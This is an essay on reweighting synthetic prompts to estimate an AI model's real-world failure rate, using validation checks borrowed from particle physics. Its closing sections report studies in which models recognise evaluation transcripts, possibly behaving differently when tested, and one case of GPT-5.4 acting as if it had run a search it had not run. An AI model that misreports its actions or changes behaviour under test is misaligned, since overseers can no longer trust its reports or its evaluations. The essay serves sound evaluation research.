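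Some of the differences were very large. With GPT-4o as the simulator, 1.0% of the customer's messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Weighting on this property alone would give each short message a weight of 29 and reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 simulated messages to about 112. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a persona prompt based on their findings, but the simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tested.

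The error can go in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, and changing the simulator moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. In both studies, the people were also acting out assigned tasks, so neither study measures how much simulated users differ from customers with problems of their own.

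For each of their 24 simulators, Mehri and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish real from simulated conversations, using descriptions of user behaviour from 5,000 of each. The classifiers were correct between 90.9% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two simulators closest to real users on coding tasks, produced too many thanks and pleasantries and too few terse messages and firm instructions. After reweighting, the surplus would do little harm, but the shortage matters more because a few terse simulated conversations would have to represent many real ones.

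Combining simulators helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues picked Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random to simulate the user in each coding conversation, the divergence from real users fell from 0.246 to 0.226. That is still eight times the divergence between two groups of real users.

People may not notice differences that a classifier finds easily. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), annotators ranked real and generated prompts by how likely they were to have a human author, and the average ranks were almost equal, at 1.25 and 1.26. By contrast, in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 reconstructed the last user message in 998 WildChat conversations, and a judge model scored how much the real and reconstructed messages resembled a user's. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. An evaluator therefore shouldn't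 infer good overlap from prompts that look natural to a reader.

Prompts written as attacks are further from ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries. The average similarity in word use was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the real queries. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, as the paper notes, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

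Poor overlap may matter less when an evaluator only wants to rank versions of a system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared 1,000 production conversations with 250 simulated ones for each version of a customer-service agent. Its simulator preserved the production ranking better than a baseline did.

### More features, less overlap

Adding features makes matched prompts more comparable but worsens overlap. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues described this tradeoff for medical and social research in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017), and textbooks such as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) now cover it.

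Small differences across features add up. If 16 independent features each follow the bell curves above at a distance of 0.5, each feature alone gives an AUC of 0.64 and leaves 78% of the sample. Together they are equivalent to a single feature at a distance of 2, which gives an AUC of 0.92 and leaves 1.8% of the sample.

Two recent comparisons of real or verified texts with synthetic ones show the same pattern. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) studied notes like those social-service caseworkers write, and *K-BrowseComp* (2026) studied questions for testing web-browsing agents in Korean. The last two columns convert the AUCs into effective sample sizes, the first assuming bell curves and the second using the limit that holds for any shape.

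| Texts and features | AUC | Sample left, bell curves | Sample left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case notes: word count | 0.554 | 96% | 97% |
| Case notes: 16 surface features | 0.822 | 18% | 40% |
| Case notes: embeddings | 0.966 | 0.1% | 8% |
| Questions: length | 0.789 | 28% | 48% |
| Questions: length, category and type | 0.828 | 17% | 39% |
| Questions: embeddings | 0.887 | 5% | 25% |

The case notes overlap almost perfectly in word count, but the embedding classifier's AUC stayed at 0.965 even after matching the notes on length.

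D'Amour and colleagues worked out how demanding good overlap is. Suppose the samples are equally large and the classifier's true probability never goes below $\eta$ or above $1-\eta$. Then no classifier can be right more than $1-\eta$ of the time, and the divergence can't exceed

$$(1-2\eta)\,\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is about 1.76 nats however many features the evaluator uses. Fifty features could then add at most 0.035 nats of new information each on average, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.57 for normally distributed features. Real and synthetic prompts are unlikely to be that similar across fifty features.

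The solution is to discard information that doesn't affect failures, such as the final punctuation mark in the earlier example. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a systematic way to do this, the prognostic score, which summarises everything the features reveal about the outcome. For prompts, this could be a predicted probability of failure. The synthetic set would then need prompts at every level of predicted risk, but not with every combination of features. This relies heavily on the prediction being accurate, especially for deployment prompts unlike any the evaluator has tested.

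### Clipping, trimming and writing new prompts

Clipping, which sets a maximum weight, reduces noise but moves the estimate back towards the unweighted one. In the two-topic example, capping weights at 2 raises the effective sample size from 390 to 537 and lowers the estimated failure rate from 3.8% to 3.3%.

Clipping can cause much more bias when overlap is poor. For bell curves 3 standard deviations apart, capping weights at 10 raises the effective size of 10,000 prompts from about 1 to about 630. But the region where the cap applies contains 77% of deployment traffic and gets only 33% of the total weight after clipping. The estimate looks much more precise, but it mostly reflects prompts from a region with only 23% of deployment traffic. An evaluator who clips should report the result at several caps. If the result keeps rising or falling as the cap goes up, it still depends heavily on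 the largest weights.

Trimming removes prompts where overlap is poor, which narrows the target and can leave almost no prompts. D'Amour and colleagues proved that if the best classifier has accuracy $A$, at most $(1-A)/\eta$ of the pooled examples can have probabilities between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. For the simulator that Mehri and colleagues' classifier identified 99.6% of the time, keeping only probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 would leave at most 3.7% of the conversations.

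Writing new prompts is usually the better remedy because it can fill a gap. The evaluator can describe what the deployment prompts with scores near 1 have in common and have a generator write many similar prompts, since the weights will correct any surplus. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) generated a whole dataset to match the mix in a week of production traffic. On Excel tasks, an agent's average accuracy score was 4.29 on the old test set and 3.71 on the new one, so the choice of prompts affected the score substantially.

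### When the effective sample size looks best where overlap is worst

Evaluators often use the effective sample size as a warning sign for poor overlap. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) found that it is only as reliable as the weights used to compute it. Li studied decisions such as which customers should receive an offer when the budget covers only some of them. The task was to use records from an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would do. Each record in which both rules made the same choice got a weight of 1 divided by the probability of that choice.

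When Li used the true probabilities, a low effective sample size was a useful warning. It ranked unreliable estimates above reliable ones with an AUC of 0.85. Li then replaced the true probabilities with estimates from three models:

| Source of the probabilities | AUC of the warning |
|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.85 |
| Boosted trees | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.54 |
| One constant probability | 0.05 |

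With the constant probability, the warning was almost perfectly reversed, with larger effective sample sizes accompanying larger errors. The median error was 0.037 in the quarter of cases with the lowest effective sample sizes and 0.349 in the quarter with the highest. A constant probability makes all the nonzero weights equal, so the effective sample size only measures the share of records in which the two rules agreed. That share was highest where the true probabilities were most extreme.

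When Li estimated the probabilities with boosted trees, the warning still appeared, but the weighted estimates were less accurate. Between 37% and 63% of them were off by more than 10%, compared with 6.3% when Li used the true probabilities. Clipping would not have prevented this, because Li's setup already limited every weight to at most 50.

Prompt reweighting differs from Li's setting because every synthetic prompt gets a weight, but a poor classifier can mislead in a similar way. A classifier that learns nothing weights all 10,000 prompts equally, so the effective sample size is 10,000 however far apart the sources are. If the sources are bell curves 3 standard deviations apart, the effective size should in theory be about 1, but a classifier that outputs the square root of the correct odds gives about 1,050. Even the correct weights usually give around 40 in a sample of 10,000, because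 the sample rarely includes the prompts with the largest weights.

Comparing the effective sample size with the AUC can expose some of these errors. The underconfident classifier still ranks prompts correctly, so its AUC is 0.98. At that AUC, the correct weights can't give an effective sample size above about 380 for the 10,000 prompts, so a value of 1,050 means the weights are too flat. The comparison can't expose a classifier that learned nothing, since its AUC is 0.5. Before trusting a large effective sample size, an evaluator should check whether a more flexible classifier separates the sources better.

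## How physicists test whether reweighting worked

A reweighting algorithm always produces weights, even if they leave the two samples clearly different. Physicists therefore check the reweighted data before they use it. The table lists their main checks, starting with the weakest.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One variable at a time | Wrong proportions of a single feature | Wrong combinations of features |
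| Check classifier | Wrong combinations of features | Mismatches in small groups |
| Tails of the weights | Small groups that are too rare or too common | Differences outside the classifier's features |
| Validation region | Weights that fit the training data but not other data | Errors that occur only in the data of interest |
| Closure and signal injection | Faults in the procedure as a whole | Differences that the constructed test case lacks |

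### Comparing one variable at a time

The quickest check compares the distribution of each variable in the two samples, before and after reweighting. To compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance with weights, the evaluator adds up weights instead of counting prompts. The synthetic share at or below a value $t$ is then

$$F_{\text{syn}}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,x_i \le t} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

How small the distance should be depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 deployment prompts and an effective sample size of 500, the distance between two samples from the same distribution would exceed about 0.07 one time in twenty. Rogozhnikov's reweighter left no variable with a distance above 0.0075, but a few thousand prompts would be too few to confirm a match that close. The distance is also insensitive to differences at the ends of a distribution. If the synthetic set lacks the longest 2% of deployment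 prompts but otherwise matches, the distance is only about 0.02.

The chi-squared per degree of freedom divides a variable into $B$ bins and compares the gap in each bin with the gap that chance would produce. With the weights scaled so that both samples have the same total, it is

$$\frac{\chi^2}{\text{d.o.f.}} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{(W_b - N_b)^2}{\sum_{i \in b} w_i^2 + N_b},$$

where $W_b$ is the total weight of the synthetic prompts in bin $b$ and $N_b$ is the number of deployment prompts. A value near 1 means that the gaps are about as large as chance would make them. The denominator contains squared weights because a few heavily weighted prompts give a noisier total than many light ones. If 160 synthetic prompts with a weight of 4 stand for 600 deployment prompts, the gap of 40 adds 0.51 to the sum. Treating the weighted total of 640 as a plain count would add 1.29 and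 overstate the mismatch.

Two variables can match perfectly on their own and still differ in combination. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 deployment prompts and a weighted synthetic set with the same total:

| | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, deployment | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Health, weighted synthetic | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Coding, deployment | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Coding, weighted synthetic | 250 | 250 | 500 |

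In both samples, half the prompts are about health and half are long, so the samples match perfectly in every one-variable comparison. But if the model fails on 6% of long health prompts and 1% of all others, the true failure rate is 3.0% and the weighted estimate is 2.25%.

### Training a classifier on the reweighted data

A classifier can detect this mismatch only if it can combine features. Giving high scores to long health prompts and short coding prompts yields an AUC of 0.65. Logistic regression with separate terms for length and topic would have an AUC of 0.5 on the same data, and so would boosted trees with only one split each.

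Rogozhnikov argues for a check classifier because physicists usually go on to train another classifier on the weighted simulation, to pick out the rare decay they want to study. The weights are good enough if that later classifier can't exploit the remaining differences between the simulation and real collisions. Physicists already know that the two differ, so they have little use for a test of whether the distributions are identical. Instead, they train a classifier of the same kind as the later one to separate weighted simulation from real data, and score it on data that neither it nor the reweighter used in training.

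The weights enter both the training of the check classifier and its score. With $s$ for the classifier's output, $i$ running over synthetic prompts and $j$ over deployment prompts, the weighted AUC is

$$\text{AUC}_w = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_i \left[\mathbf{1}(s_j > s_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_j = s_i)\right]}{n_{\text{dep}} \sum_i w_i}.$$

If a deployment prompt scores 0.5 and the only two synthetic prompts score 0.2 (weight 3) and 0.6 (weight 1), the weighted AUC is 3/4.

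On Rogozhnikov's 11 variables, the check classifier still separated the samples easily after reweighting by binning. It separated them much less well after either machine-learning method, although the ordinary classifier's weights left a small mismatch at one end of the check classifier's scores.

An AUC of exactly 0.5 is too strict a target for a finite sample. With 2,000 deployment prompts and an effective sample size of 500, the AUC of a classifier that has learned nothing has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so 0.52 could easily occur by chance. A smaller effective sample size increases this standard deviation, which makes it easier for poor weights to pass.

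Eschle (2024), in *Studies on R_K with Large Dilepton Invariant-Mass*, describes a related danger. This doctoral thesis from the LHCb experiment prepares a comparison of how often a B meson decays into electrons and into muons. Eschle used a boosted-tree reweighter to correct four variables in the simulation, computing the weights in ten folds. A check classifier, also trained in folds, then compared the result with simpler weights from histograms in two set-ups:

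- With only the variables that the reweighter had used, the boosted-tree weights were no better than the histogram weights.
- With additional variables that later steps of the analysis relied on, they were slightly better.

Eschle reports these outcomes in words, without AUC values. Testing the weights on additional variables follows Rogozhnikov's argument more closely, because the later analysis will use those variables. The small gain suggests that histograms can be nearly as good as trees when there are only four variables to correct.

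Eschle warns against tuning a reweighter to make the AUC as low as possible, because this rewards isolated large weights, which bias the check and make the reweighting worse. For example, suppose a single synthetic prompt has a weight of 300. A check classifier trained on it could learn that prompts of this kind are synthetic, and then give low scores to similar deployment prompts in the held-out fold. The AUC would fall even though the match had not improved. Eschle therefore treats a low AUC as evidence of agreement only if the weights are small enough and the reweighter is sufficiently regularised. A held-out AUC well below 0.5 is a reason to look for isolated large weights.

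### Locating a mismatch from the tails of the weights

As with the missing calendar questions, a severe mismatch in a small group hardly changes the AUC. Das, Favaro and colleagues (2023), in *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks*, use the same classifier to find such groups. They convert its output for each event into an estimated density ratio of reference to generated data. After reweighting, the same step estimates the correction that is still missing:

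$$\rho(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{w(x)\, p_{\text{syn}}(x)}.$$

This ratio is 1 everywhere if the weights are right. Values above 1 mark prompts that are still too rare in the weighted synthetic set.

In one test, Das and colleagues took simulated jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce, and removed all those above a certain mass. They trained classifiers on 100,000 jets from the cut sample and 100,000 from the complete one. The AUC was close to 0.5. Nearly all jets had a ratio near 1, but a long tail of large ratios contained only jets from the complete sample. By selecting the jets in this tail, they recovered the heavy jets that the cut had removed.

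The tails can also reveal faults in variables that nobody planned to compare. Das and colleagues examined a neural network that generates collisions with a Z boson and up to three jets. Among its two-jet and three-jet events with ratios below 0.06, at least 95% had two jets closer together than is possible in the real data. Other events in the tails showed that the network poorly modelled the mass of the softest jet, a variable physicists do not usually check for this kind of generator.

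The researchers looked at reference events where the ratio was large and at generated events where it was small. The same division makes sense for prompts. If the weighted set has too few prompts of some kind, most examples of that kind will be in the deployment sample, so the evaluator should read the highest-scoring prompts there. The lowest-scoring synthetic prompts show which kinds the weighted set still has too many of.

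Some extreme ratios come from noise in the classifier. In the jet test, Das and colleagues reduced this noise by combining 25 versions of the classifier, and they repeated the whole exercise to confirm that the result was stable. Prompts with extreme ratios should have something in common if the mismatch is real, such as being questions about test results, and should be unrelated if the ratios come from noise.

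### Predicting collisions outside the training region

Searches for new particles often need weights for collisions that physicists could not use in training. Physicists can therefore test the weights on data the reweighter did not learn from. A good match there is stronger evidence that the reweighting worked than a good match on the training data.

The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for a new heavy scalar resonance decaying into the Higgs boson*, looked for a heavy particle that decays into a Higgs boson and a second new particle, called Y. The Higgs boson and Y each decay into two b quarks, which leaves four b jets in the detector. Ordinary collisions can also produce four b jets, so CMS had to predict this background. It took collisions with three clearly identified b jets and a fourth jet that narrowly missed the standard for a b jet (3b collisions), and reweighted them to match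 collisions with four clearly identified b jets (4b collisions). The 3b collisions correspond to synthetic prompts and the 4b collisions to deployment prompts.

In each collision, CMS picked the pair of jets that looked most like a Higgs boson, which has a mass of 125 GeV, the usual unit in particle physics. It then divided the collisions by how far the mass of that pair was from 125 GeV:

- **Control region**, 30 to 60 GeV away, for training the reweighter.
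- **Validation region**, 20 to 30 GeV away, for testing the weights.
- **Signal region**, less than 20 GeV away, where the new particles would appear.

CMS trained a boosted-tree reweighter on 13 variables, separately for the 2016, 2017 and 2018 data. In the control region, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances fell towards zero and the check classifier's AUC was 0.5. But CMS had used these two checks to choose the reweighter's settings, so the good result was partly due to that selection.

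The match was less close elsewhere. Because of how CMS paired the jets, the control region had no collisions in which Y had a mass between 95 and 155 GeV, so the weights had to bridge this gap. To test whether they could, CMS repeated the analysis as if the Higgs boson had a mass of 205 GeV, using only collisions from outside the real signal region. In this independent sample, the predictions for individual bins were off by up to about 10%. CMS also found a 10% discrepancy in the validation region, for Y masses on either side of the gap.

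The table shows how far the predicted number of 4b collisions was above or below the observed number, based on the published event counts.

| Region | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (training) | −2.1% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Validation | +1.6% | +1.9% | +3.5% |
| Signal | +3.7% | +6.7% | +5.8% |

The predictions for the signal region were too high in all three years. Random variation in the observed counts is only about 0.5%, so it can't explain gaps this large.

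CMS allowed for errors of this kind in its uncertainties. It added a 10% uncertainty for bins with Y masses between 62 and 188 GeV, which is more than the overshoot in any year. It based a separate uncertainty for the total on the yields in the validation region. The overshoot in the signal region was 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as in the validation region, depending on the year, so checking only the validation region would have made the reweighting look more accurate than it was. The largest uncertainty in the background came from the limited number of 3b collisions in the signal region.

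With all these uncertainties included in the final fit, CMS found that the data agreed with the predicted background. The largest deficit had a global significance of 2.65 standard deviations, after allowing for the many masses that CMS searched. It occurred at a Y mass of 150 GeV, inside the gap in the training data. Chance or an overestimated background at that mass could have contributed to the deficit.

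Only some of these errors would matter for a weighted failure rate. A 6% error shared by all weights cancels in the weighted average. For the same reason, it doesn't change the AUC or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, so neither can be used to detect it. Errors that differ between bins do affect the average, but a 10% error would often be tolerable. In the two-topic example from the start, raising all the health weights by 10% changes the estimate from 3.8% to 3.9%. A search for a small excess of collisions needs more accurate weights.

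The CMS Collaboration's earlier paper, *Search for Higgs boson pair production* (2022), used a similar design to look for pairs of Higgs bosons that decay into four b quarks. CMS trained Rogozhnikov's reweighter on collisions in a ring around the expected masses of the two Higgs bosons and applied the weights inside the ring. It first required each variable to match on its own, then accepted only settings for which a check classifier had an AUC of 0.5. CMS did not examine the 4b collisions in the signal region until it had fixed and validated all its methods.

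To validate the method, CMS repeated it with the centre moved from masses of 125 and 120 GeV to 179 and 172 GeV. It trained a new reweighter on the ring around the new centre and predicted the 4b collisions inside the ring. The prediction agreed with the data, with a goodness-of-fit p-value of 53%, meaning that chance alone would produce a worse fit about half the time. The p-values for individual categories ranged from 12% to 83%.

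CMS still turned the remaining doubts into numbers:

- Where the predicted and observed totals in the validation region differed by more than one standard deviation, it added an uncertainty of 1.5% to 4.7%.
- It trained further reweighters on different parts of the ring, some with collisions similar to those inside and some with higher or lower energies. The spread of their predictions became an uncertainty on the shape of the background.
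- In its smallest category, the validation region had so few collisions that CMS added an uncertainty of 30% to 33%.

A validation sample that small could only have revealed a large error. An evaluator who tests weights on 30 held-out deployment prompts has the same problem, even if the weights pass.

### Closure and signal injection

A closure test runs the whole procedure on data with a known answer. Eschle applied every step of the analysis to a control decay with a known ratio between electrons and muons, and recovered the correct value. This tested the weights together with the event selection and the final fits. The test was not fully independent, because the weights came from the muon version of the same control decay.

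An evaluator can build a closure test from the synthetic set alone. The evaluator splits the set in half and turns one half into a pretend deployment sample by randomly keeping, say, health prompts three times as often as coding prompts. The model's answers have already been scored, so the evaluator knows the failure rate in this sample. If reweighting the other half does not reproduce that rate to within sampling error, something is wrong with the code, the settings or the choice of features. Success is weaker evidence, because the same generator wrote both halves, and real users' prompts may differ from the generator's in ways the test does not include.

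Signal injection tests whether a procedure would hide the effect researchers are looking for. In both four-b-quark searches, some collisions from the new process could have ended up among the 3b collisions. Reweighting would then have included them in the background estimate and made a real signal look smaller. In the 2022 search, the CMS Collaboration added simulated Higgs pairs to artificial data and fitted the result using a background estimate that contained such contamination. Even for signals five times as large as the search's expected sensitivity, the fit recovered a signal compatible with the one added. In the 2026 search, the collaboration ran a similar test up to the same strength, and the results with and without contamination agreed within one standard deviation.

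For prompts, the evaluator could inject pretend failures, for example by having a program mark every synthetic or deployment prompt that names a medicine as a failure. The deployment sample then gives the true rate of this "failure" without scoring any answers. If 6% of deployment prompts name a medicine but the weighted synthetic estimate is 4%, the weights would probably also underestimate any real failure that such prompts tend to cause. The test is informative only for properties that the reweighter did not use.

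### A permutation test for a proposed density ratio

None of these checks says by itself how large a difference could be due to chance. Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, give a significance test for the hypothesis that a proposed ratio $r$ is correct:

$$p_{\text{dep}}(x) \propto r(x)\, p_{\text{syn}}(x).$$

An ordinary permutation test shuffles the source labels at random and asks whether the real data look unusual next to the shuffled versions. This works if both sources should have the same distribution. It does not work for weighted data, because health prompts should be more common in deployment traffic even if the weights are perfect. Bordino and Berrett therefore shuffle in a way that preserves the proposed ratio:

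1. Pair prompts from the synthetic set with prompts from the deployment sample at random.
2. In each pair, let $x_i$ be the prompt with the synthetic label and $x_j$ the one with the deployment label. Swap their labels with probability $r(x_i)/(r(x_i) + r(x_j))$.
3. Repeat with new pairs for a fixed number of rounds, such as 50, to reach a shuffled dataset.
4. Starting from that dataset, run the same number of rounds 99 separate times, which gives 99 comparison datasets.
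5. Compute any measure of mismatch on the real data and on each comparison dataset.

In the two-topic example, suppose a synthetic health prompt with a ratio of 3.5 is paired with a deployment coding prompt with a ratio of 0.375. The swap probability is 3.5/3.875, or about 0.90, so health prompts tend to end up with the deployment label. If $r$ is the same for all prompts, every swap probability is one half and the method becomes an ordinary permutation test.

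With $H$ comparison datasets, of which $k$ have a mismatch at least as large as the real data, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + H}.$$

If the proposed ratio is correct, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time, for any sample size and any measure of mismatch. This guarantee is exact because the real data and the comparison datasets are all the same number of rounds away from a shared shuffled dataset.

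The guarantee requires a ratio that does not depend on the data used in the test, so Bordino and Berrett estimate the ratio on one part of the data and test it on another. In simulations with 250 test examples per source, they tested at the 5% level and varied the number of examples used for estimation from 100 to 2,000. The test rejected the true ratio in 5% of runs, ratios from a flexible estimator in 5.5% to 9.5%, and ratios from a logistic regression with the wrong form in 6.5% to 52%. Bordino and Berrett count the rejections above 5% as false alarms because they want to know whether any ratio of a given type fits the data. But rejecting a badly estimated ratio is the correct result for an evaluator who wants to know whether these particular weights are right.

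A simpler approach would use the ratio to draw a subsample of synthetic prompts that should resemble deployment traffic, then run an ordinary two-sample test. In the simulations, this approach detected errors less often because subsampling discards data. Nearly constant ratios also seemed harder to test than extreme ones.

If an evaluator has scored some deployment answers, the test can also check whether prompts with the same features lead to the same results in both sources. Bordino and Berrett tried this on diamond prices, using 80% of the data to estimate the ratio and 20% for the test. They detected a change in the relationship between a diamond's measurements and its price in 15% of runs with a sample size of 200 and in 72% with 2,000. An existing method designed for this problem detected it in 80% of runs at the larger size. A few hundred scored answers may therefore be too few to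 reveal a real difference.

A p-value does not measure how much an error matters. With enough data, the test will reject any estimated ratio, even one whose errors would change the failure rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and it may accept a poor ratio when there is little data.

### A protocol for prompts

The steps below are a proposal for adapting these checks to 10,000 synthetic and 2,000 deployment prompts. The checks have worked in physics, but they may not work as well for text.

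1. **Split the data.** Assign prompts to five folds, keeping related prompts together. Weight each fold with a reweighter trained on the other four. Also compute $r(x)$ for the fold's deployment prompts, which the permutation test needs.

2. **Compare single features.** Calculate the weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for every numerical feature, and compare shares for topics and other categories. Include some features that the reweighter did not use.

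3. **Train the check classifiers.** Use at least two kinds, such as boosted trees on the feature table and regularised logistic regression on embeddings. Train them with the weights, but do not include the weights among the features. Score every prompt with a classifier that did not train on it or on related prompts, and compute the weighted AUC.

4. **Build the null distribution.** Within each fold, swap source labels by Bordino and Berrett's rule, using that fold's $r(x)$. Then retrain the check classifier and recompute the weighted AUC. Repeat this 99 times or more, and compare the real AUC with the results. The retraining matters, because a flexible classifier finds some chance differences in any dataset. The rule needs a positive $r(x)$ for every prompt, so weights of exactly zero call for a small lower limit, which the evaluator should also use in the failure rate.

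5. **Read the tails.** Take the 50 deployment prompts with the highest scores and the 50 synthetic prompts with the lowest. Look for shared properties that could affect the failure rate, and add them to the features if necessary.

6. **Test on later traffic.** Fit the weights to one month's deployment prompts and repeat the comparisons with the next month's. A worse match may reflect overfitting or a real change in what users send.

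The p-value from step 4 is approximate, because each fold's prompts helped train the weights for the other folds. For a strict test, the evaluator needs to set aside prompts that no reweighter has used. Setting aside 20% would leave 400 deployment prompts and 2,000 synthetic ones. If the weights reduced the synthetic prompts to an effective sample size of 780, chance alone could produce an AUC between about 0.47 and 0.53. The strict test would miss many moderate mismatches, so it suits evaluators with larger deployment samples.

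If the checks lead to changes in the features or settings, the final check also needs new data.

The published results should include the following:

- the number of prompts from each source, the effective sample size and the largest weights
- the distance for each feature before and after weighting, with a note of which ones the reweighter used
- the weighted AUC of each check classifier, its value before weighting, and the null distribution
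- the kinds of prompts in the tails, with examples if privacy allows
- the results on later traffic
- the number of feature sets and settings that the evaluator tried before choosing the final one

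## Why a passed check can mislead for language-model prompts

A weighted synthetic set passes the checks if it differs from deployment traffic by no more than chance would produce. A set that passes can still give the wrong failure rate under several conditions, and an evaluator can test for most of them.

### Failures in a tiny share of traffic

Suppose the synthetic set matches deployment traffic perfectly, except that it lacks one kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of traffic. The best possible classifier ranks these prompts above every synthetic one and can only guess about the rest, so its AUC is

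$$0.999 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.5005.$$

With 10,000 prompts from each source, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.004, eight times this signal. The evaluator would need about 2.7 million prompts from each source for the signal to reach two standard deviations.

If the model fails on half of the missing prompts, the estimate leaves out about 50 failures per 100,000 prompts. By comparison, Williams and colleagues found that in about 35 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

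Reading the highest-scoring deployment prompts can reveal a missing kind of prompt even when the AUC doesn't. A sample of 10,000 should contain about ten such prompts, and they may rank near the top if the features describe them well. A sample of 2,000 should contain about two, with a 14% chance of none. If the evaluator suspects a particular kind, such as questions about combining two medicines, a program can count those prompts in a much larger traffic log, because counting doesn't require scoring answers. For kinds that nobody suspects, stress tests can reveal a failure but not how often users would trigger it.

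### How much error a given AUC allows

The AUC of the best possible classifier limits the error in the estimated failure rate. We can derive the limit from a classifier that predicts "deployment" for every prompt on which the model fails and "synthetic" for every other prompt. Let $R$ be the true failure rate in deployment and $R_w$ the weighted estimate without sampling error.

Draw one deployment prompt and one weighted synthetic prompt at random. The classifier ranks the pair correctly if the model fails on the deployment prompt and passes the synthetic one. If the model fails on both or passes both, the result is a tie, which counts as half. The AUC of this classifier is therefore

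$$R(1-R_w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R R_w + (1-R)(1-R_w)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(R - R_w).$$

The best possible classifier does at least this well. If the estimate is too high instead of too low, swapping the two predictions leads to the same limit, so

$$|R - R_w| \le 2\,\text{AUC}_{\text{best}} - 1.$$

If the model fails only some of the time on a given prompt, the classifier can predict "deployment" with the same probability as a failure, and the argument still works. The best classifier ranks prompts by the ratio of their frequencies in the two sources. This is a standard result, which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves for detectors of machine-written text.

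In the example with the missing 0.1%, the limit is 0.1 percentage points, or 100 failures per 100,000 prompts, and the actual error is about half that. The limit is useful for common failures but weak for rare ones. Even an AUC of 0.51 allows an error of up to 2 percentage points, which is more than the unweighted failure rate of 1.8% in the two-topic example.

A result from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that the limit isn't far from the worst case. Write $\delta$ for the largest error that any pattern of failures could cause, a quantity known as the total variation distance. The best AUC is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta - \delta^2/2$. Combining the two results gives

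$$1 - \sqrt{2\,(1-\text{AUC}_{\text{best}})} \;\le\; \delta \;\le\; 2\,\text{AUC}_{\text{best}} - 1.$$

If the best AUC is 0.52, the worst possible error is between 2.0 and 4.0 percentage points.

A trained classifier's AUC gives no such guarantee, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed. In the earlier example with too few long health prompts, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.5, which would make the formula's maximum error zero. But the failure rate was off by 0.75 percentage points, and the best classifier had an AUC of 0.65. The guarantee also holds only if the classifier's input includes everything in the prompt that affects the model's response.

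An evaluator can't prove that a check classifier is the best possible, but can test its sensitivity by planting a known difference between the two sources. For example, the evaluator could remove all prompts that mention a child from the synthetic set, if they make up 5% of the total weight, and repeat the check. If the two sources matched before, the best possible AUC is now about 0.525. A classifier that still scores 0.50 on a large sample is too weak to support any conclusion. Stronger candidates include language models fine-tuned on the full text of the prompts.

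### Tests that look like tests

A check classifier that uses the same features as the reweighter can find mistakes in how the reweighter matched those features, but not differences that the features don't capture. If the only feature is topic, for instance, neither can detect that there are too few prompts with false premises. The tested model's response can still depend on anything in the prompt, including any system prompt and tool descriptions.

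One such difference is the presence of signs that a prompt comes from a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each was ordinary use or an evaluation. In their June 2026 figures, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from production traffic. These labels alone correspond to an AUC of about 0.97. The model's reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py.

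Weighting can't correct for synthetic prompts that the model almost always recognises as tests. If it labels 99% of synthetic prompts as tests but only 5.4% of deployment prompts, matching the two shares would give each of the remaining synthetic prompts a weight of about 95. A set of 1,000 synthetic prompts would then have an effective sample size of about 11. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations instead, the model labelled 5.1% as evaluations, almost the same as in production.

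Other test sets are harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 test records and 333 deployment records, including both chats and coding sessions. Twelve models distinguished the two groups with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each major company did better than its predecessors. The wording of the question also affected the results. A fixed set of questions chosen for one model understated other models' ability by up to 0.08, so a model that seems unable to recognise a test may be able to when asked differently.

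### Recognising a test and behaving differently

The failure rate is wrong only if the cues change the model's behaviour. If the model detects every test but behaves as it would with real users, the rate is unaffected.

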